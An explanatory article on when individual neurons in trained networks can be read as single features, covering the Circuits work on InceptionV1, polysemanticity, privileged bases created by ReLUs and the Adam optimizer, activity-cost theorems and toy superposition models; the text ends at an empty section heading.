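# When Single Neurons Can Be Read as Single Features: The Conditions for Neuron-Level Interpretability

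## What a neuron-level explanation assumes

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set during training, not on instructions written by a person. Neuron-level interpretability is the attempt to explain such a network by working out what each neuron detects and how the connections between neurons combine those detections into more complicated ones. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks much as a programmer might reverse engineer software without its source code. Its best-known results concern image classifiers, in which researchers have found neurons that respond to curves, dog heads and cars, and have traced how some of these arise from simpler neurons in earlier layers.

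A neuron-level explanation assumes that the input properties a network represents correspond roughly one-to-one with its neurons. This holds in some places in networks and not in others. Where it does not hold, a researcher can still write a plausible but wrong account of the neurons.

### Neurons, weights and features

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and puts out a new list, its activations. A neuron is one entry in that list. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight (a number fixed in training), adds up the products and a constant known as the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Much of the work on image models deals with the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron B with inputs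 a₁ to aₙ:

B = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Activity in the earlier neuron raises B's total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. If the total is below zero, B is silent; otherwise it "fires".

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images until recently, compute the same neuron at many places in the picture. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, for instance five by five, with one weight for each relative position. The grid can show what a neuron responds to and where in its field of view it does so.

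A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers dispute what counts as one feature, but most in this area share a picture of how networks store features. In this picture, a layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and each feature has a direction in that space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the point moves along that feature's direction. A feature is neuron-aligned if its direction lies along a single neuron's axis. A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated features is polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an "ideal" image classifier in which every neuron would fire only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout.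 Real classifiers have some neurons like this.

### The Circuits program

The most sustained attempt to explain a network neuron by neuron began at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks the way early biologists studied cells, by looking closely at small parts. They made three claims and labelled all of them speculative.

"Zoom In" claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. It treats individual neurons as a special case, though often the most helpful one to discuss. It also claims that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that people can also understand. Its third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The evidence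 for universality was only anecdotal. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had been found in several image models with different designs. The paper does not expect the research program to fail if universality is false, but researchers would then have to study a few important models one at a time.

Nearly all the detailed work concerned a single network, InceptionV1, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. In slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The amount of checking behind those figures varied widely. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the team's catalogue of early neurons, says that some neurons had whole articles devoted to them and many others got a few minutes of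 inspection.

Curve detectors received the most attention because they sit between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for things like ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. InceptionV1 has ten of them in layer mixed3b, each responding to curves at a different orientation. Several kinds of evidence suggest that they detect curves, and each kind could mislead in a different way.

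Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the neuron fires more. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that for curve-detecting neurons the result is a curve every time, even when the procedure also rewards variety. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the evidence is causal. But these pictures are extreme inputs, and a neuron could behave differently on ordinary photographs.

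Dataset examples address that gap. Cammarata took over 800 images from across the activation range of one neuron, number 379, and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Strong activations went with clear curves and weaker ones with flattened or tilted curves. Many of the strongest images were photographs of clocks, which raises the worry that the neuron detects clocks, so the team also traced which parts of the previous layer's activity had driven it and found that they were curves. Still, the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of its average output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, since some "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves, but the neuron could also have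 a minor second function.

Drawn stimuli give the experimenter more control. Simple artificial curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the angles became rounder. When the team rotated an image that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family began to fire.

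The last kind of evidence comes from the weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those of opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program that set hand-designed weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only their account of how curve detection works. They report that the artificial neurons came close to the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This would be hard to explain if the account were badly wrong. The account may still be incomplete, since the real detectors also have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

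### A car detector, step by step

Neuron 447 in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, is a car detector with a finished explanation. The explanation refers to three neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to car windows, one to car bodies and one to wheels.

Each of the three detectors has its own activation at each position in the image, and each connects to the car detector through its own grid of weights. The window detector's strong positive weights are near the top of its grid, and the wheel detector's are near the bottom. Windows above wheels therefore give the car detector a large total input.

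Suppose, using invented numbers, that windows in the right place add 3 to the total, wheels in the right place add 3, a car body adds 2, and the bias is −5. An upright car then gives 3 + 3 + 2 − 5 = 3, and the neuron fires. A wheel leaning against a wall gives 3 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. An upside-down car has its windows and wheels where the weights are low, so they add little to the body's 2, and the neuron doesn't fire. With these numbers, the neuron is close to a logical AND over parts in their proper places.

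This explanation assumes that the three inputs are detectors for windows, bodies and wheels. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the feature visualizations in such diagrams to variable names and the weights to code. Someone who doubts the names has to check how the network builds those neurons from the previous layer, then check the layer before that, if necessary all the way back to the pixels. Many connections in InceptionV1 also pass through a narrow intermediate step, and the published weight diagrams simplify this by multiplying the two steps together, which ignores one ReLU.

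In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of forming another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition.

### What a weight means

The car example generalizes. If neuron A represents *a* and neuron B represents *b*, the weight from A to B measures the direct effect of *a* on *b*. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight of 2 between two neurons cannot be interpreted without knowing what the neurons represent.

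Suppose neuron A feeds into neuron B, a car detector, with a weight of 2. If A responds only to wheels, each unit of wheel adds 2 to B's total, so wheels count as evidence for cars. If A instead responds equally to wheels and dog snouts, its activation is wheel + snout, and it adds 2 × wheel + 2 × snout to B's total. The same weight now makes snouts count as evidence for cars too, which a good classifier ought to avoid.

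The network may well prevent snouts from activating B in a way that this one weight doesn't show. If a neuron C responds only to snouts and connects to B with a weight of −2, the total input to B from A and C is 2 × (wheel + snout) − 2 × snout = 2 × wheel, so snouts have no effect on B. A researcher who labelled A a "snout detector" after seeing many dog photographs among its top examples would wrongly read the weight of 2 as a link from snouts to cars.

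What holds in every case is a statement about feature directions. If a feature has direction d, with components d₁, d₂ and so on along the neurons of a layer, then its effect on B's total is

w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

For wheels, the direction over neurons A and C is (1, 0), and with weights (2, −2) the effect is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−2) = 2. For snouts, the direction is (1, 1), and the effect is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The sum reduces to a single term only when a feature is aligned with one neuron, in which case that neuron's weight alone determines the feature's direct effect. Reading weights one at a time assumes this alignment. It also assumes that no other feature shares the neuron, since a shared neuron's weight applies to every feature that uses it.

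The problem is worse when both ends of a connection are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Their definition of a circuit allows directions in place of neurons, but neurons are more convenient because they are already there, while directions have to be found first.

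### Selectivity, coverage and causal use

People use the premise "A means *a*" to make three different claims. Selectivity means that the feature is present when the neuron fires. Coverage means that the neuron fires when the feature is present. Causal use means that the network's later computation depends on the neuron for that feature. Each can fail while the others hold, and each failure affects how a weight can be read in a different way. If selectivity is poor, the weight also carries other features. If coverage is poor, other neurons carry part of the feature, and the weight shows only some of its effect. If causal use is missing, the neuron is still linked to the feature, but the behaviour being explained does not depend on that link.

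*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a made-up example to show why testing only selectivity or only coverage is not enough. A neuron fires only on pictures of pets, and among the test images it fires on two dogs and a cat. A selectivity test alone would accept the label "animal", because every image that makes the neuron fire contains an animal. A coverage test alone would accept "dog", because the neuron fires on every dog. Scoring the overlap between the images where the neuron fires and the images that fit the label singles out "pet". Lists of top-activating images, the quickest and most common way to label a neuron, provide evidence about selectivity at high activations but almost none about coverage.

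Even for curve detectors, the evidence is weaker on coverage than on selectivity. Cammarata and colleagues gave no figure for coverage because clear curves are so rare in photographs that a few mislabelled images, among the many where the neuron barely fires, would dominate the estimate. Their tests with drawn curves give partial evidence. The mixed3b family of curve detectors covers two large ranges of orientation poorly, and neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help cover these ranges.

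In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured how closely language-model neurons come to firing on all and only the inputs that fit their descriptions. They tested 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, chosen from those whose machine-written descriptions had scored best in an earlier project. The neurons fired on 64% of the test inputs that fitted their description, and about half of the inputs they fired on fitted the description. (The paper calls these figures precision and recall, the reverse of the usual convention for a detector.) The earlier scoring missed these errors because it used ten text samples per neuron, five of them chosen because the neuron fired strongly on them. A neuron that fires only on "2000" can get a perfect score for the description "the years 2000 and 2001", because "2001" will rarely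 appear in the sample.

Showing that a network uses a neuron causally requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers set the neuron's activation to zero or to some baseline and check what the network gets wrong. When Olah's team removed a neuron that responds to right-facing heads with necks, InceptionV1 began to misclassify animals facing right, which is the kind of specific error we would expect from the neuron's label.

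Broader ablation studies gave less clear results. Many of them used a class selectivity index, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted from neuroscience. The index compares a neuron's average activation on the image category that activates it most with its average activation on the others. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between this index and how much overall accuracy falls when the neuron is removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because removing a neuron that matters a great deal for one category hardly changes an average over all of them. Selectivity did predict a neuron's importance for accuracy on single categories. According to the review, even this relationship was weak, since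 some highly selective neurons were critical for a category but many were unimportant.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also objects that ablating a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need to learn it, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. This result is limited as evidence against the Circuits program, because a network that could have managed without selective neurons may still rely on the ones it has. Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a feature. A curve detector that helps to recognise clocks, wheels and cups would score low on the class selectivity index even if it tracked curves faithfully.

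Huang and colleagues used a more targeted intervention. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt contains a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match, as it should if the neuron carries the year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the causal role their descriptions implied. The network might still use such a neuron as one of many that carry the year together, in which case replacing its activation alone would change little. The neuron would then be relevant, but this wouldn't justify reading its weights as if it carried the year by itself.

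## Why activation functions and activity costs can align features with neurons

Reading weights one at a time is sound only for features that lie along a single neuron's axis. A layer has infinitely many other directions, so we should expect features to lie along neuron axes only if something distinguishes those axes from the rest. Activation functions do this because they act on each neuron separately. But features need not lie along these axes unless there is also some advantage in giving a feature its own neuron. One such advantage is lower total activity, which can be analyzed exactly.

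### Why a linear layer has no special axes

Take a hidden layer without an activation function. It computes h = Wx from its input x, and the next layer computes y = Vh. Now choose any matrix M that has an inverse, replace W with MW, and replace V with VM⁻¹. The output becomes

y = VM⁻¹MWx = VWx

This is the same output as before for every possible input, although each hidden neuron may now respond to something quite different.

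Suppose two hidden neurons hold the features "wheel" and "snout", and a later neuron reads them with weights (2, 0), so only the wheel feature affects it. For an image with wheel = 3 and snout = 1, the later neuron receives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, its neurons hold (wheel − snout)/√2 and (wheel + snout)/√2, which for this image are √2 and 2√2. If we rotate the later neuron's weights in the same way, they become (√2, √2), and the neuron still receives √2 × √2 + √2 × 2√2 = 2 + 4 = 6.

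A researcher would find a wheel neuron in the first version but not in the second, even though both make the same predictions and so fit the training data equally well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the network makes one set of axes special. Their example is a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. Researchers have found meaningful directions in word embeddings, such as one for gender, but have no reason to look for them along the coordinate axes.

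### What a ReLU changes

A ReLU after the hidden layer removes most of this freedom. Suppose one input gives two neurons totals of −2 and 1, and another gives them totals of −1 and −1. The ReLU turns the first pair into activations of 0 and 1, and the second into 0 and 0. If we rotate the totals by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU, the first pair becomes −2.12 and −0.71, and the second becomes 0 and −1.41. The ReLU then turns both pairs into zeros, and no choice of later weights can recover the difference between the two inputs.

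Some changes to a ReLU network's weights still leave its output the same. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. Neurons in the same layer can also swap places if their weights and biases move with them. But flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias can't be cancelled by flipping its outgoing weights, because ReLU turns an input of 3 into an activation of 3 and an input of −3 into zero.

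Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that for a ReLU this list is complete. They asked when a matrix applied just after an activation function can cancel the effect of an invertible matrix applied just before it. Without an activation function, this is possible for every invertible matrix. With a ReLU, it is possible only for reorderings combined with positive rescalings. With a sigmoid, a smooth function that maps every number to between 0 and 1, it is possible only for reorderings. They also proved that if all the reorderings and positive rescalings map some finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, each ray must lie along a neuron's axis, so the axes can be recovered from the symmetries.

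Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that classified about 87% of its test photographs correctly. They applied a random matrix to one layer's totals just before the ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. Random rotations lowered accuracy considerably more than random reorderings with rescaling did, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, they counted how many units an automated method could interpret by matching each unit's activations with visual concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLUs, the count fell when they replaced the neurons with rotated combinations of neurons. Rotation did not reduce the count in two image models that had no activation function at the place they measured. This suggests that the activation function, rather than some general property of trained networks, made individual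 neurons easier to interpret.

Some features in a ReLU network may still not be neuron-aligned. Godfrey and colleagues also connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. If both networks had placed the same features on single neurons, reordering and rescaling the neurons would have been enough to translate between them. At most layers, this reduced accuracy by less than about 10%, a surprisingly small loss, but an unrestricted linear map worked clearly better. The gap is consistent with some features being spread over several neurons in at least one of the networks.

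### MLP neurons and the residual stream

The distinction matters in transformers, the design behind today's large language models, because a transformer contains both sorts of layer. For every token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Each layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and adds its results to it through another.

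The stream itself has no activation function. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Its coordinates are in the same position as those of the linear layer above, so asking what coordinate 512 of the residual stream "detects" makes little sense without some further reason. (Residual image networks such as ResNet-50 are different, since they do apply activation functions to the stream or whenever a layer reads from it.)

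Inside an MLP layer, by contrast, a matrix maps the stream to a larger set of hidden neurons, typically four for each coordinate of the stream. An activation function then acts on each neuron separately, and another matrix maps the result back to the stream. These hidden neurons have a privileged basis and seem to have more room, and information can bypass them through the stream. They therefore seemed good candidates for the methods that had worked on InceptionV1, but the 2021 paper reports that forming hypotheses about them was much harder in practice. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

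A privileged basis is therefore only a minimum requirement for interpreting single neurons. It makes studying them individually reasonable, but they may still have no simple meaning.

### The optimizer as another source of special axes

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few of the residual stream's coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This contradicts the rotation argument, which predicts nothing unusual along these coordinates. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, and none would stand out.

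Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur in a set of numbers. If features lay in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher. After they randomly rotated the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, which showed that the extreme values were tied to the original axes.

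They then went through the possible causes:

- Layer normalization, a step that rescales the stream before each layer, depends slightly on the axes. The team replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the extreme values remained.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the team rotated the whole trained model, its performance barely changed.
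- They also trained new models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. With one rotation shared by all layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and showed up in the rotated coordinates that the layers work in. With a different rotation at every point, they almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one.

The last result shows that transformers don't need special axes in the residual stream. Something about training produces them as a side effect, and the main suspected cause was the Adam optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

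Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, which makes its path depend on the programmer's choice of axes. On the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0). In coordinates rotated by 30 degrees, the same gradient is (0.87, 0.5), but Adam moves along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the new first axis instead of 30.

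Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally because they had not trained a model without it. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran this test on a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple stories. The extreme coordinates appeared with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such division.

Newer work shows the same dependence elsewhere in transformers. An attention head uses the product of two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys, to determine which tokens to attend to, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the result. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training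 the relative difference between their query-key products was 56%. Singh also proved that some other optimizers, including Muon and Shampoo, keep such copies equivalent.

Together these results are strong evidence that Adam can single out axes that the architecture doesn't. They are much weaker evidence that those axes carry readable features. An extreme value on one coordinate shows that the coordinate is unusual, but several features could contribute to that value. Two copies of an attention head can also diverge without either becoming easier to interpret.

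### What it costs to mix two sources

An activation function or optimizer can distinguish the axes without determining whether an aligned code is better than a mixed one. An activity cost can determine this, at least in simple cases. The theory comes largely from neuroscience, where researchers ask why some brain cells respond to one thing, such as the animal's position, and others to a mixture. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. The output of a ReLU neuron cannot be negative either.

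Suppose a layer has to represent two independent underlying quantities, called sources, x₁ and x₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Sources can be negative but activations can't, so each neuron needs a bias that raises its lowest value to zero.

With one source per neuron, the activations are x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1. The mean squared activity of a neuron equals the variance of its activation plus the square of its mean. Each activation has variance 1/3 and mean 1, so each neuron's mean squared activity is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the total for both is 8/3.

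Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the neurons hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The variance of each is still 1/3. But the first neuron's value drops to −√2 when both sources are at −1, so it needs a bias of √2 to stay nonnegative, and by symmetry so does the second. Each neuron's mean squared activity is now 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, for a total of 14/3. The rotated code holds the same information as the original but requires almost twice as much total mean squared activity.

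Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version of this. Their first theorem assumes the following:

- The sources are independent, with mean 0, the same variance σ², and values that reach from −a to a.
- Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the sources plus a bias, and is never negative.
- The total variance of the neurons is fixed at some value C above zero. Otherwise the cheapest code would be complete silence.

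Under these conditions, a code has the lowest possible mean squared activity only if every neuron depends on at most one source. The proof follows the example. Write M_jk for the weight of source k in neuron j. Since the sources are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, and neuron j needs a bias of a times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Squaring that sum produces a term for each weight and a cross term for each pair of weights in the same neuron. The total cost is then

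(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² × (sum of |M_jk| |M_jl| over all neurons j and all ordered pairs k ≠ l)

The first part is the same for every allowed code. The second part is the amount that mixing adds, and it is zero only when no neuron has two non-zero weights. In the example, the first part is (1 + 3) × 2/3 = 8/3, and the rotation adds 2, for a total of 14/3.

A code that represents one source and ignores all the others can satisfy this theorem's conditions. A second theorem rules out such codes by requiring that the next layer can reconstruct the data exactly. The data may be a mixture of the sources, so the network need not receive them separately. The second theorem also assumes that the sources contribute to the data with equal strength and in perpendicular directions, that the reading weights have a fixed total size, and that, as before, activations are a linear function of the sources plus a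 bias. Under these conditions, the codes with the least activity represent every source, and no neuron represents more than one.

### Where the proof stops

The second theorem requires activations to be linear in the sources. The published version did not state this requirement, and Whittington and colleagues later showed with a counterexample that the theorem fails without it.

The counterexample uses four neurons for the same two sources. One neuron holds the positive part of (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and another holds its negative part, with the sign flipped to make it nonnegative. The other two neurons do the same for (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so all four neurons depend on both sources. Only one neuron of each pair is active at a time, so the code needs no bias. Its activity cost is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with reading weights of the same total size. The 4/3 is lower than the 8/3 above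 because larger reading weights allow smaller activations.

Splitting x₁ and x₂ into positive and negative parts also has an activity cost of 2/3, the lowest any nonnegative code can reach in this setting. The aligned code therefore ties with the mixed one. Alignment lowers the activity cost by reducing biases, so it gives no advantage when a code has no biases. This limits what we can conclude from the theory about ReLU networks, because a ReLU makes this kind of split possible.

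The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on data built from six independent sources, with penalties on activity and weight size. In networks with a single linear hidden layer, neurons specialised in single sources when nonnegativity and both penalties were present, and mixed sources when any of the three was missing. In deeper ReLU networks, neurons specialised in every layer as long as the data were a linear mixture of the sources. When they cubed the inputs, so that recovering the sources required nonlinear computation, neurons in the early layers mixed the sources and only those in later layers specialised.

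Ordinary networks only partly meet these conditions. ReLUs keep activations nonnegative, and weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps weights small, but direct penalties on activity are less common. In theory, these conditions could push features to align with neurons, but how strongly they do so in a particular image or language model has to be measured.

### Why the joint range of the sources matters

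Independence makes the proof easy, but it is a stronger condition than alignment needs. In the example, the rotated code had a higher activity cost because x₁ and x₂ could both be −1 in the same input. Suppose instead that they are uniformly distributed over the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, so they never take extreme values together. Each source can still reach −1 on its own, so the aligned code still needs biases of 1. But the lowest value of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is now −1/√2, so the rotated code needs smaller biases. Every neuron has a variance of 1/6 in both codes.

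| Joint range of the sources | Code | Bias per neuron | Total mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | One source per neuron | 1 | 8/3 |
| Full square | Rotated by 45 degrees | √2 | 14/3 |
| Diamond | One source per neuron | 1 | 7/3 |
| Diamond | Rotated by 45 degrees | 1/√2 | 4/3 |

The mixed code is now much the cheaper of the two. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly where the change happens. They considered a layer with more neurons than sources, whose activations are again a linear function of the sources plus a bias and never negative, and from which the next layer must recover the sources perfectly. The cost is the mean squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. Measure each source from its mean, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no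 further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code then gives each neuron at most one source if and only if every possible mixture of sources, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, satisfies

(lowest value of the mixture)² + (sum of w_j w_k × covariance of sources j and k, over ordered pairs j ≠ k) > sum of (w_j × lowest value of source j)²

For two uncorrelated sources, the condition compares the squared bias of one mixed neuron with the summed squared biases of the two separate neurons that could replace it. If only one weight is non-zero, the two sides are equal, which does not count against alignment. With weights (1, 1) and the square, the mixed neuron's squared bias is 4 and the separate neurons' sum is 2, so separate neurons require less activity. With the same weights and the diamond, the mixed neuron's squared bias is 1 and the sum is still 2, so the mixed neuron requires less activity.

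The proof starts by fixing how strongly the layer encodes each source. The weight penalty is then lowest when the sources have perpendicular directions, as they do in a code with separate neurons, so only the activity cost can favour mixing. If the inequality holds, splitting any mixed neuron into separate ones lowers its activity cost. If the inequality fails for some mixture, we can lower the activity cost by adding a very weak neuron with that mixture to the separate code and weakening the separate neurons to match. This leaves the weight penalty almost unchanged. The strength of the weight penalty therefore does not appear in the condition.

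The condition can also be stated geometrically. The lowest values and the covariances define an ellipse, and separate neurons are optimal exactly when this ellipse fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. For both the square and the diamond, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. If we gradually cut the four corners off the square, the circle continues to fit until the square has become a regular octagon, with about 17% of its area removed. If we cut off more than that, mixing is better.

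Separate neurons are therefore optimal however strongly the sources are correlated, as long as every combination of extreme values occurs in the data. Dorrell and colleagues tested this in a nonlinear network that took an image with a single lit pixel and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, different neurons encoded region and position. Removing corner combinations from the training data made neurons encode a mix of the two, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though that was a more drastic change.

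In practice, a combination also has to be common enough to matter. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a million inputs has as much influence as any other. Dorrell and colleagues tested a dataset of four corner points, one of which had a probability of only 1%. When they made the penalty for reconstruction errors small enough, the network stopped reconstructing that point accurately and mixed the sources. Real networks always make some errors, so rare combinations may do little to keep features apart.

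A neuron that represents one feature can appear to respond to several if the researcher has not thought to test for that feature. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron tracked one object, but when an analysis left out the third object, the neurons that tracked it seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two.

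### Features that exclude each other

Features that never occur together should often share neurons if they vary in both directions around a middle value, though this does not hold for all features. In the diamond, an extreme value of x₁ forces x₂ to be zero, so the mixed code can use smaller biases.

Many features that interest interpretability researchers, however, are zero when absent and positive when present to some degree, as with a dog snout. A neuron dedicated to snouts needs no bias, so mixing snouts with other features cannot eliminate one. Whittington and colleagues proved a theorem for the extreme case, in which each input contains exactly one of several equally common categories. If activations are nonnegative and the reading weights have a fixed total size, each neuron in the code with the lowest activity cost again responds to at most one category.

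The reason is the size of the weights needed to read the activations. Suppose category A produces activations (1, 0) in two neurons and category B produces (0, 1). Each pattern has a total squared activity of 1, and the next layer can tell them apart with weights whose squares add up to 2. If A produces (0.8, 0.6) and B produces (0.6, 0.8), each total is still 1, but the patterns are so similar that the squared weights must add up to about 25.5. For a given amount of squared activity, the weights can be smallest when the patterns are perpendicular. Nonnegative patterns are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both, so the smallest weights require each category to have its own neurons.

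How often features occur can change this result when some inputs contain neither feature. Suppose two on/off features never occur together and are each present with probability p. A neuron that fires only when both are absent has a mean squared activity of 1 − 2p, while two dedicated neurons have a combined 2p. By Dorrell and colleagues' condition, mixing becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 1/4. We could also call the new neuron a dedicated detector for "neither", so whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the list of features we start with. Most specific visual or linguistic features are surely present in less than a quarter of inputs, and for these, dedicated neurons still use the least activity.

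This holds only when there are enough neurons. Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than sources, and Whittington and colleagues' reconstruction theorem assumes at least as many. A layer with fewer neurons than useful features can't give each feature its own neuron, however low the activity cost would be. Features that rarely occur together are then natural candidates to share neurons, because they seldom interfere with each other.

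## What small ReLU networks show about dedicated neurons

A network with too few neurons for all its useful features has to leave some out or represent several with the same neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for a person to inspect every weight. Each neuron represented a single feature in some of these networks and several in others, depending mainly on how rare the features were and how much each one counted in the loss.

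### The data and the two networks

Nobody has a list of the features that a real network uses, so the experiments use synthetic data. Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. We can think of these numbers as the activations of a much larger, ideal network that has a separate neuron for every feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The features are independent and, in most of the experiments, equally sparse. The calculations below use p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is present.

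The network has to pass the n features through a hidden layer with only m units, fewer than n, and then reproduce the input. Its loss is

L = sum over inputs x and features i of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ′ is the output for feature i. The importance Iᵢ is a weight that the experimenter chooses, and it stands in for how useful a feature would be in a real task. A classifier that has to tell many dog breeds apart would lose a lot without a floppy-ear detector, for example, and very little without most other detectors.

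Elhage and colleagues trained two versions of this network. The first has a linear hidden layer and a ReLU only at the output:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The second also has a ReLU in the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is the matrix W with its rows and columns swapped, so the same weights write a feature into the hidden layer and read it out. The bias b acts only on the outputs.

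The linear version can show whether features are in superposition, meaning that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Superposition causes interference, because each feature also shows up in the readings of others. But rotating the linear version's hidden layer doesn't change its output, so it can't show anything about individual neurons, and studying dedicated neurons requires the second version.

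### Two features in two neurons

A small calculation shows why the hidden ReLU matters. Two hidden units have room for two equally important features. In the linear version, a code with one feature per unit reproduces the input perfectly, and so does the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

With a hidden ReLU, the rotated code sends (x₁ + x₂)/√2 to one neuron and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 to the other. When x₂ is larger than x₁, the second input is negative, so that neuron outputs zero. Both of the network's outputs then equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, even though the features differ. The expected loss is p/6 − p²/8, compared with zero for the code that gives each feature its own neuron.

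There is no penalty on activity here. The ReLU alone favours alignment, because a mixed code needs negative values and the ReLU removes them.

### Two features in one hidden unit

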